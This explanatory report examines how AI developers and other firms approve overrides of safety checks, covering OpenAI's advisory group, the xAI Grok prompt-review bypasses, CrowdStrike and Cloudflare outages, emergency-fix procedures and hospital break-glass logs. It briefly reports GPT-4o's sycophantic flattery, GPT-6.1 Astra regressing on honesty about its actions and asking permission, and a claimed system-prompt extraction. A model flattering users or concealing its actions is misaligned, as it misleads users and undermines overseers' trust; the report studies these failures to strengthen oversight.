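At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The decision-maker's duties under the *Preparedness Framework* include "accepting any residual risks". The group cannot stop a release by withholding its advice, because OpenAI expressly denies it the power to "filibuster" and lets leadership decide without its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. The board can review a decision and, where necessary, reverse it.

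Under this arrangement, an override can look like an ordinary approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no exception for deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the chief executive decides what risk to accept. A chief executive who wants to deploy a model against the group's advice can find the remaining risk acceptable, and the record will then show an approval.

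OpenAI must document why it considers the risk acceptable and what could foreseeably undermine that justification. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An employee could compare the recommendation with leadership's decision to see whether leadership had gone against the advice.

Accounts of the board's role differ in emphasis. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the board's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on new models, including Astra. Under the framework, the committee reviews decisions leadership has already made. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power is strong if the committee hears about a release in time, but it does not require leadership to get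 the committee's agreement first.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, he said at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

OpenAI's fast track speeds up review when there is a new danger, but a team that wants to skip a test still has to go through the review. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently while the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI had already made the group responsible for maintaining such a process in the beta version of the framework.

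These rules may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff supply the advisory group's evidence. OpenAI says the team still exists. The advisory group can judge only the evidence that staff bring to it, so cutting those staff would weaken the check without changing anyone's right to decide.

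Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can block a Risk Report by refusing to approve it, a power that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. The board and the trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies on competitors being less careful. Because this requirement depends on the reason given, not the size of the risk, an executive could avoid it by giving a different reason.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained an emergency clause. The company could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the officer could approve substitute safeguards only if those safeguards gave the same level of assurance as the required ones.

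Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous-capability threshold can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework names two councils inside Google DeepMind and one at Google as examples. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. One executive will find it harder to pressure a council than to pressure a single officer. But the framework doesn't specify which council would take a given case, so outsiders can't tell who would have to agree to an exception.

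### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint approval body, the Deployment Safety Board, before any of these frameworks existed. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. The board reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds, including GPT-4, before they were first released or used in other products. Details of two disputes about the board became public in 2026.

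In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board had cleared it. According to a summary in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam of an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's own board, and a director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally afterwards. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that GPT-4 was involved, but the company later confirmed that it was.

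Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported Campbell's view that the model had not posed a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree, as a "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

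If these accounts are right, the two companies had agreed to get the board's approval, but Microsoft's engineers could put GPT-4 into Bing without it. OpenAI's directors also could not object to the test, because nobody had told them about it.

The other dispute is whether a model needed the board's approval at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The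 New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. TokenFeed, a weaker source, adds that Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway.

Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Altman faced questions about his honesty on the stand. He accused Musk of wanting to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety board. Murati was describing a conversation from about two and a half years earlier, and Altman could have misunderstood the legal advice rather than lied about it.

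An honest misunderstanding would have been just as dangerous, because a model would have missed its review based on advice the lawyers had not given. To prevent this, whoever grants a clearance should send it directly to the approver in writing. Murati did the next best thing by asking Kwon. It also helps to settle in advance who decides whether a check applies. Under OpenAI's current framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes that decision in unclear cases, so an executive should ask the group rather than rely on a lawyer's opinion.

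### Grok and the review that staff could skip

xAI had a review rule for its chatbot Grok, and somebody got round it. The trouble began in February 2025, when users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, in the belief that it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained.

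At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions again, this time for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised, that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review for such instructions.

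xAI says both changes were bypasses because nobody with authority had approved them, but outsiders have only the company's word for that. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which implies that they could do so until then. It also said it would publish the instructions and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The February incident had already shown that one employee could change what Grok told millions of people, and this was still possible less than three months later.

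An AI company can enforce a review only by closing the other routes to the live system. One engineer proposes a change, a colleague approves it with separate credentials, and the deployment software blocks any change that hasn't gone through both steps. The software also has to check that the two accounts belong to different people. No engineer keeps a password that can alter the live settings directly. If the company needs such a password for disasters, it can keep the password sealed and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses it. The approval software needs the same protection, or an administrator can switch off the review requirement, make the change and switch the requirement back on.

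OpenAI's framework contains parts of this. For models with High capability, it requires a formal process for system changes, including a way to roll them back and approval by more than one person for critical infrastructure. OpenAI also lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased model weights. On paper, an engineer may need a colleague's approval to access the weights, while the chief executive alone can accept the risk of releasing the model, unless the board steps in.

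### Matching the approver to the act

The requester should be the human who runs the work and will answer for the result, even if an AI agent is doing the work. If too many people can make requests, approvers will get more than they can read. But if an engineer who finds a fault at night has to find a vice-president before requesting an override, the engineer may bypass the check.

Who must approve an act should depend on what the act can do. The arrangement below is based on the kinds of block that suit each check. Acts that are harder to undo need approvers who are more senior and more distant from the requester.

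| Act | Who may request it | Who must approve it | If no approver answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run or tightening a live filter | Anyone on duty | Nobody beforehand; another person reviews it the next day | Go ahead |
| Loosening a live filter before tests finish | The engineer on call | A second engineer and the safety officer on call | Leave the filter as it is |
| Restarting work after a suspected breach | The research lead on call | Safety and security staff, with evidence that the alarm was false | Keep the work stopped |
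| Limited hosted release before safeguard tests finish | The head of the product | A safety executive outside the product team, after risk staff verify the facts | Wait |
| Internal deployment before evaluation finishes | The head of the research team | A safety executive outside research, after risk staff verify the facts | Wait |
| Any exception that the chief executive wants | The chief executive | Two members of the board's safety committee | Wait |
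| Anything above an absolute ceiling | Nobody | Nobody | Wait for the check |

Two people approve the riskier acts, but their jobs differ, as in the trading rule. If both just sign, each may assume the other has read the evidence. Risk staff should therefore have to write down what they checked and what they could not confirm before the executive sees the request.

### When the usual approver will not do

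Suppose the head of research wants to start using a new model in-house before its evaluation is finished, and the safety lead who must approve this reports to the head of research. Even if the safety lead is honest and brave, the arrangement fails ESMA's test of independence, because the head of research sets the lead's pay and can give the next such decision to someone more agreeable.

An approver from another department, such as the general counsel, doesn't report to the head of research but probably can't judge whether a half-finished cyber evaluation is reassuring. The company can have the safety lead write the technical assessment, which the head of research may answer but not edit, and give the decision to an executive in a separate reporting line. That executive's bonus should not depend on the launch. Short terms can also put pressure on reviewers to approve requests. OpenAI limits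 its advisers to one-year terms partly to bring in fresh perspectives, but this also lets leadership quietly drop one who keeps saying no. Longer terms, with removal only by the board, would remove that pressure.

If the chief executive requests an override, nobody else in the company's management is independent of the requester. International auditing standards treat override by managers as a risk in every organisation, because the people who run the controls can also tell others to ignore them. A chief executive who asks a subordinate for approval will usually get it. If the chief executive designates someone else to decide, as OpenAI's framework allows, that person owes that role to the requester.

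The board then has to decide before the release. Being able to reverse a decision afterwards is enough for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but it helps very little once the weights are public. Directors are slower than executives and know less about the model, and some will defer to a successful founder. Even so, OpenAI's history suggests that a board needs a smaller power than dismissal. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Staff pushed back, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, and Altman returned within days. Refusing one release for two weeks would be far less disruptive than dismissing the chief executive, so the board is more likely to do it when it should.

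Two directors are enough for this purpose, and they should be able to get technical advice from someone outside the chief executive's control. If they can't agree, or don't answer, the release stays on hold. Without that default, a chief executive could send a request late on a Friday and treat silence as consent.

At night, the approver may be asleep. OpenAI's procedure for suspected breaches handles this sensibly by letting on-call staff stop without finding anyone senior. The same principle suits most decisions made at night. One person can make the system more restrictive alone, but needs a second person who is awake to make it less restrictive.

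Some emergency fixes can't wait for that second person, and EU financial rules already provide for emergency changes to technology. An engineer who must act alone should be able to make only changes that a colleague can reverse in the morning. An exception that lets work proceed without passing a safety check can nearly always wait until then.

The better remedy is to have more than one approver on call. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver answers within 15 minutes four times out of five. With only one, a fifth of urgent requests go unanswered, and engineers will soon learn to act without asking. With three, called in turn, the chance that none of them answers falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, if their absences are independent. But three approvers in San Francisco tend to be asleep at the same hours, so the real chance would be much higher. An approver in London would help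 more than a fourth in California, if they have the same authority and can see the same test results.

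## Putting out an emergency fix before full testing

The strongest case for releasing a change before testing is finished is usually an emergency fix, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out poison recipes. But the fix can also cause harm, because engineers often write it at night and in a hurry, and a change to a live system can reach every user within seconds. The security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have both published detailed accounts of updates to protective software that took down their own customers' systems.

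### Restoring an old version or deploying a new one

Staff can often choose between restoring an earlier version, known as a rollback, and deploying something new, such as a filter or a rewritten instruction. A rollback is normally safer because the earlier version passed its tests and then ran in public for weeks, which is better evidence than a team could gather in an hour. Staff mainly need to confirm that it still works with whatever has changed since.

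Rolling back to an old version brings back its faults and removes any unrelated protections that staff have added since. If last week's update made a chatbot too flattering but also closed a loophole that let users extract weapons advice, rolling it back reopens the loophole. Someone should therefore read the list of changes before reversing them. Rollback also can't fix the problem once the model's weights are public.

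### The EU rule for emergency changes

Financial firms in the EU have to plan for untested fixes in advance. Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Firms' procedures for managing emergency changes must "provide adequate safeguards". Firms also need procedures to document, re-evaluate, assess and approve those changes after making them. Workarounds and patches are included, so even temporary fixes must go through this process.

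Approval after the event could easily become a formality, because Article 17 sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't specify what happens if the approver refuses. It also doesn't define an emergency or list any tests that a firm must always run. An AI developer that copies the rule should fill these gaps, starting with a requirement to remove or replace any fix that the approver rejects.

The article also requires firms to keep the people who approve changes independent of those who request and implement them. The European Commission says this is to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that someone evaluates changes objectively. The requirement has no exception for emergencies, so although approval can come later, the engineer who wrote the fix can't approve it. The clause refers to separate "functions", so a teammate who helped with the fix is probably not independent enough either.

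Firms must also identify in advance how they will abort or recover from a failed change, and who is responsible. Under Article 10, they need emergency procedures for installing patches, deadlines for installing them and a way to escalate missed deadlines.

### CrowdStrike's fast route

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company therefore tested new versions heavily and released them in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could stay one or two versions behind.

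CrowdStrike also sent out small settings files that specified which suspicious behaviour its software should look for. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that this "Rapid Response Content" was meant to help the company react quickly to new threats. An automatic validator checked each file, but the company did not release the files in stages. It sent 10 to 12 such updates a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, a report on testimony to Congress.

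At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that crashed Windows. Teiss' *CrowdStrike Implements Changes Following July Outage Incident* reports that the file disabled more than 8.5 million devices, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to the definition behind the file, which listed 21 pieces of information to compare, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The validator missed the problem because it, too, was written as if there would be 21.

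CrowdStrike's staff had reason to trust the file because this type of update had passed a stress test in March, and the company had since released four such files without trouble. But neither the stress test nor those releases had tested the 21st value. A good record is evidence only about the conditions it covers. For example, an AI filter that has worked for months in English conversations may still fail the first time someone uses it on computer code.

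CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but a computer stuck in a crash could not simply download the correction. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online. A company that relies on rollback needs to know that it will still work after the fault occurs.

CrowdStrike sent the update "as part of regular operations" to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not as an emergency fix. The company had built a fast route for urgent threats and was also using it for work that could have waited a day.

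CrowdStrike's own repair was more orderly. The company first changed the validator to reject any file that required a particular 21st value. This crude restriction removed the immediate danger and gave engineers time to do the proper repair carefully. Within a week, CrowdStrike had added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, and it planned to make the corrected software available to all affected customers by 9 August.

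CrowdStrike also began testing every new settings file and releasing it in stages, pausing at each stage to watch for trouble. It hired two outside firms to review its software. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the software could detect repeated crashes and put itself into a safe mode. Of these changes, staged release would probably have limited the damage most, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the fault.

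Customers can now also delay settings updates or stay on a version they trust. That makes sense for a hospital worried about crashes, but an AI developer should be more careful about offering the same choice, because a business customer that postpones a fix for dangerous answers leaves its own users, and possibly other people, at risk.

### Cloudflare's supporting change

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, the company was protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall had to hold more of each request in memory for inspection, so engineers began gradually rolling out an increase in the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

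During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. They didn't need the tool at the time and believed it had no effect on customers, so they turned it off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December, and by 08:48 websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic were returning errors. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the outage ended a minute later.

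Cloudflare's engineers had followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule. They had used this off switch several times before, but never on a rule of this type, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare had carefully released the change to customers' protection, but the outage came from this supporting change, which had seemed harmless.

The software blog Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) suggests that staff presumably saw the change as routine, and adds that people's judgement of risk is always imperfect. That is a good argument for making gradual release automatic, because engineers who can skip it for minor changes will also skip it for risky changes they mistake for minor ones.

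The outage also complicates the rule that anyone on duty may stop an AI system or tighten its filters without asking. Switching something off is also a change, so an AI developer should rehearse switching off each important feature before an emergency.

Cloudflare had already had an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November, when another settings change reached its whole network at once. It had planned to make such changes gradual but hadn't finished the work when the second outage happened in December. It then froze all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

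Cloudflare also prioritized a company-wide repair plan. Its *Code Orange* (2025) admitted that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By May 2026, the company had built a system that releases settings in steps, monitors the effects and automatically reverses bad changes. Most internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

When a Cloudflare server can't read new settings, it now keeps the last ones that worked where possible. If there are none, Cloudflare has decided product by product whether to let traffic through or stop it. An AI developer could likewise keep its old safety filter running when an update is corrupt. If no working filter remains and the model can give seriously dangerous answers, the system should stop answering.

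The November and December repairs had also taken too long, partly because Cloudflare's security systems blocked its engineers from using tools they needed. Some of those systems depended on services that were down. Cloudflare created backup routes for 18 key services and tested its emergency procedures in April 2026 with more than 200 staff. An AI developer may have the same problem if its engineers use the company's own model to write and review repairs. Those engineers need a way to fix the model while it is switched off.

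### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

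Engineers had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the adjustments weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

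Before the launch, staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. They also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed that risk for some time.

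Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. But the numbers were positive, and OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had reacted well. OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that users were more likely to return daily to the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team found HH too sycophantic, but managers put engagement first and approved it. OpenAI's milder account says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. In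 both accounts, people who knew the model well had doubts, but favourable user data outweighed them.

OpenAI needed no emergency override to launch the model, because the testers' doubts were not formal grounds for stopping the launch. If OpenAI had required the model to pass the hands-on test, someone would have had to approve an exception and explain why.

Staff watched the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that it was behaving badly. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it follows. This was only a partial fix, but staff could deploy it quickly, and OpenAI said it reduced much of the harm. Neither of the company's posts describes how staff tested the new wording.

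Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's instructions from before and after the repair. The earlier instructions allegedly told the model to "match the user's vibe". If that is right, some of the flattery may have come from the instructions rather than the training.

On Monday, OpenAI staff began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. On Tuesday, Sam Altman announced that it was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

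OpenAI took these steps in a sensible order. The new instructions partly eased the problem within hours, while staff restored a model whose behaviour they already knew. Training a corrected model would have taken longer and produced another untested version. But the rollback was only a partial fix, because the restored March version also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI still had to work on the underlying fault.

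OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to have volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done in April.

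There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had got worse at being honest about its actions and at asking permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI held the model back even though it had improved in other ways, but one cancelled launch doesn't show how the company handles less clear-cut cases.

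### The cost of releasing a fix slowly

Gradual release has a cost in an emergency, because everyone outside the first group remains exposed to the original danger. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations an hour, and a fault produces a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000. That is 1,000 dangerous answers an hour. A new filter will stop them all if it works. If it goes wrong, it will disable another safeguard, and one conversation in 100 will produce a dangerous answer. Staff need an hour to notice. (All these figures are invented.)

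Let *p* be the probability that the filter goes wrong. If everyone gets it at once, the expected number of dangerous answers in the first hour is 100,000*p*. If 1 per cent of conversations get it first, the other 99 per cent produce 990 dangerous answers and the first group adds an expected 1,000*p*. Starting small is better if

990 + 1,000*p* < 100,000*p*, which means *p* > 0.01.

With a 5 per cent chance of failure, the expected number of dangerous answers is 1,040 if the release starts small and 5,000 if it goes to everyone. Releasing to everyone is better if the chance is below 1 per cent, but few engineers could honestly claim that much confidence in code they wrote an hour ago. The comparison assumes that nothing else is preventing dangerous answers. If staff have already switched off the faulty feature, the 990 dangerous answers don't occur, and the main drawback of starting small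 is inconvenience.

The first group has to be large enough to show whether the filter works. The old fault would have produced about ten dangerous answers an hour in 1 per cent of the traffic, so an hour with none is good evidence that the filter works. In 0.1 per cent, the fault would have produced only one an hour on average, so an hour with none would happen by chance about 37 per cent of the time even if the filter did nothing. The smaller group would still quickly reveal a badly broken filter, which would produce about 100 dangerous answers.

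Releasing a fix to a small group first helps only if staff measure the right things. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic model was such a release, and the model looked good because users liked being flattered. For a safety fix, staff need to count dangerous answers and wrongly blocked requests, and read a sample of the conversations.

### An order of steps

Suppose it is Saturday night again, and a particular phrase makes a public chatbot give instructions for making a poison. The developer could fix it in this order.

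1. Contain the harm with the simplest measure that works. The engineer on duty might make the chatbot refuse every question about toxic chemicals. That will annoy chemistry students, but it stops the recipes and makes everything else less urgent. Staff should have tested this switch in advance. For a more serious fault, they may have to stop the model altogether, as OpenAI did when it paused a long-running model in 2026.

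2. Roll back if an earlier version doesn't have the fault. Staff should try the phrase on the old version and read the list of changes since then, in case going back would remove another protection. If the phrase also works on the old version, they need a new fix. It should do nothing except address the known danger, because the GPT-4o update showed how changes that look good separately can go wrong together.

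3. Run a short list of tests that nobody may skip, whatever the hour. The company should write the list in advance and keep it short enough to finish in perhaps 30 minutes:
   - Run the fix on an exact copy of the live system. CrowdStrike's validator approved a file that crashed as soon as customers' computers used it.
   - Try the original phrase and several variations.
   - Repeat a small set of the most dangerous requests, to confirm that the fix hasn't weakened another safeguard.
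   - Send a few hundred ordinary requests, including some about household chemicals and medicines.
   - Switch the fix off and on again, because staff may need to remove it quickly.

4. Release the fix to a small share of users first. This is also a test on the public, and the EU regulation accepts testing on live systems only in exceptional circumstances, with a justification and approval. Everyone else keeps the crude restriction from the first step. The system should withdraw the fix automatically if dangerous answers or errors rise above a limit that staff set beforehand. If the results are good, staff can extend it to 10 per cent of users and then to everyone.

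5. Set an expiry date as the fix goes live, such as the following Saturday. The fix shouldn't simply disappear on that date, because the poison recipes would return. Unless someone independent has approved it by then, the chatbot should go back to refusing all questions about toxic chemicals. That gives the team a reason to finish the work, since users will complain about the restriction.

6. Finish the missing tests by a fixed date before the expiry, and name the person responsible. In this example, the full test of wrongly blocked questions takes two days, so the results could be ready by Tuesday evening. They will also help reviewers measure later what the team risked by skipping the test. The approver must be someone who neither requested nor wrote the fix. If the filter turns out to block one harmless chemistry question in five, the approver can reject it, and the engineer has to write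 a better one while the broad restriction stays in place.

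## Designing the override request and its record

Anyone who requests an override should have to write down why, so that the approver has something to judge and a reviewer can later see what people knew at the time. An engineer facing a real emergency may bypass a form that takes an hour, but people will stop noticing one that takes a single click. Hospitals mostly use very short forms, and researchers have studied what staff enter on them.

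*Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) shows a typical override request form. Apart from the login, it has only a box for the reason, so a later reviewer depends heavily on what people type there.

### The warning at a Porto hospital

A 2005 Portuguese law lets only health professionals whose speciality is directly related to genetics see patients' genetic information. At São João, a large hospital in Porto, other staff could still open genetic reports freely until May 2009. After that, anyone outside the authorised group saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences of opening the report. They could then open it if they picked one of two ready-made reasons or wrote their own.

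*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) reports that by the end of 2012, staff outside the group had tried to open a genetic report 5,608 times. They went ahead 3,071 times and gave up 2,537 times (45 per cent).

The 2,537 abandoned attempts can't all be counted as improper views that the warning prevented. In 2,366 of them, the person closed the browser, and the researchers suspect that some of these people restarted it and tried again. In the other 171, the person pressed the button for not wanting to see the report. Those clear refusals were 3 per cent of all attempts, so the warning probably stopped between 3 and 45 per cent.

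The log also can't show whether the people who gave up needed the report, because a nosy colleague and a doctor frightened off by the legal warning both close the same window. The researchers did not examine what happened to the patients, so nobody knows whether the warning delayed anyone's treatment.

In the 18 months before the warning, when the system held 2,875 reports, outsiders opened reports 842 times, or about 16 views a month per 1,000 reports. After the warning began, outsiders' attempts continued at about the same rate, but their completed views fell to about 9 a month per 1,000 reports. Retries can't explain that fall, because they add to the attempts and not to the completed views. The comparison is rough, though. The number of stored reports was growing, and staff may have had different needs in the later years, so the warning may not have caused the whole fall.

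The reasons staff gave are less encouraging. They chose the preset reason about urgency for 40 per cent of completed views, and the one stating that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group for another 27 per cent. They wrote their own reason for the remaining third. The box was empty six times, although the hospital required an answer.

The three people who overrode most often hardly varied their answers over four years. One chose "urgency" 134 times out of 137. Another chose membership of the authorised group all 131 times. The third wrote "I asked the patient's exam" in 124 of 126 cases. All three may have had good reasons every time, but their answers give a reviewer almost no way to tell one case from another.

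Ferreira and colleagues suggest replacing the ready-made reasons with one box where people write their own justification. The third user had such a box and filled it with the same sentence for four years, so free text alone probably won't solve the problem. A better form would have questions whose answers have to differ from case to case.

### A log too long to read

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It concluded that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives rounded figures from that study. About 45 per cent of the system's users had used self-authorisation, the Norwegian version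 of break-glass access, and they had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to search the log for misuse because the log was so large and many entries contained only a ready-made or uninformative reason. Assuming, for illustration, that a reviewer spent five minutes on each record, 50,000 records would take more than 4,100 hours, or over two years of full-time work.

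A hospital can read a sample of a long log, but if the recorded reasons are uninformative, the sample is no more useful than the full log. Magnussen and Stavik, in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated the logs of a large hospital and found that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

Some Norwegian staff did write informative reasons, which Rostad and Edsberg could use to work out who needed ordinary access, so that those people would no longer have to override anything. The reasons from Porto could be used in the same way. In about half of the reasons they wrote themselves, people there stated that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If they were right, the list of authorised users may have been wrong.

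Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to document why they granted themselves access. The organisation must follow up every case as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from the normal rules. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) questioned users and administrators of a hospital record system over several rounds. Staff still used exceptions extensively because they needed them to keep patients safe, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs.

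*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, attributes hospitals' need for overrides to the unpredictability of care, which is hard to capture in strict rules. AI developers mostly lack this excuse, because they know weeks ahead which tests a new model must pass and roughly how long those tests take. If a developer released half its models under an exception, poor planning would be a more likely cause than emergencies.

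### Warning fatigue

People who see many needless warnings stop reading them, a problem called warning fatigue. The Citigroup trader's pop-up with 711 alerts is an example from finance, and medication alerts are the best-known example in hospitals. Pharmacists at one teaching hospital seldom objected to overrides of "very severe" medication alerts, which suggests that overriding such alerts is often reasonable, although the rate of objections doesn't show how many patients came to harm.

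People who get used to harmless overrides may use one just as readily when it is dangerous. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center went to a drug cabinet for Versed, a sedative that a patient needed before a scan. The nurse typed "VE", but Versed did not come up because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse then used the cabinet's override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died. The nurse later told Tennessee's nursing board that staff at the hospital used overrides every day.

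The nurse had already passed several general warnings, so another would probably not have helped, but a more specific prompt might have. If the nurse had typed "sedative for a scan" and the screen had shown those words beside "vecuronium: paralyses breathing", the mismatch would have been hard to miss. An AI developer can likewise show the requester exactly what the override will do, such as "This will give 40,000 business customers access to a model that failed one of its cyber tests."

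The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to prompts for a different reason, which is that they take clinicians' time away from patients. Some hospitals put a break-glass prompt on the records of all employees who are also patients there, and on the records of those employees' close relatives, to stop colleagues from looking. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the AMA points out that the federal privacy rule does not require this. The AMA would limit the prompts to employees who ask for the extra protection.

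The AMA still considers break-glass prompts effective when a hospital shares sensitive records with outsiders, such as another hospital's emergency department, and requires them to document a clinical reason. It gives no figures for the time that blanket prompts waste, but its distinction is sensible because a prompt is worth the interruption if there's a real chance that the person should not go ahead.

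### How hard an override should be

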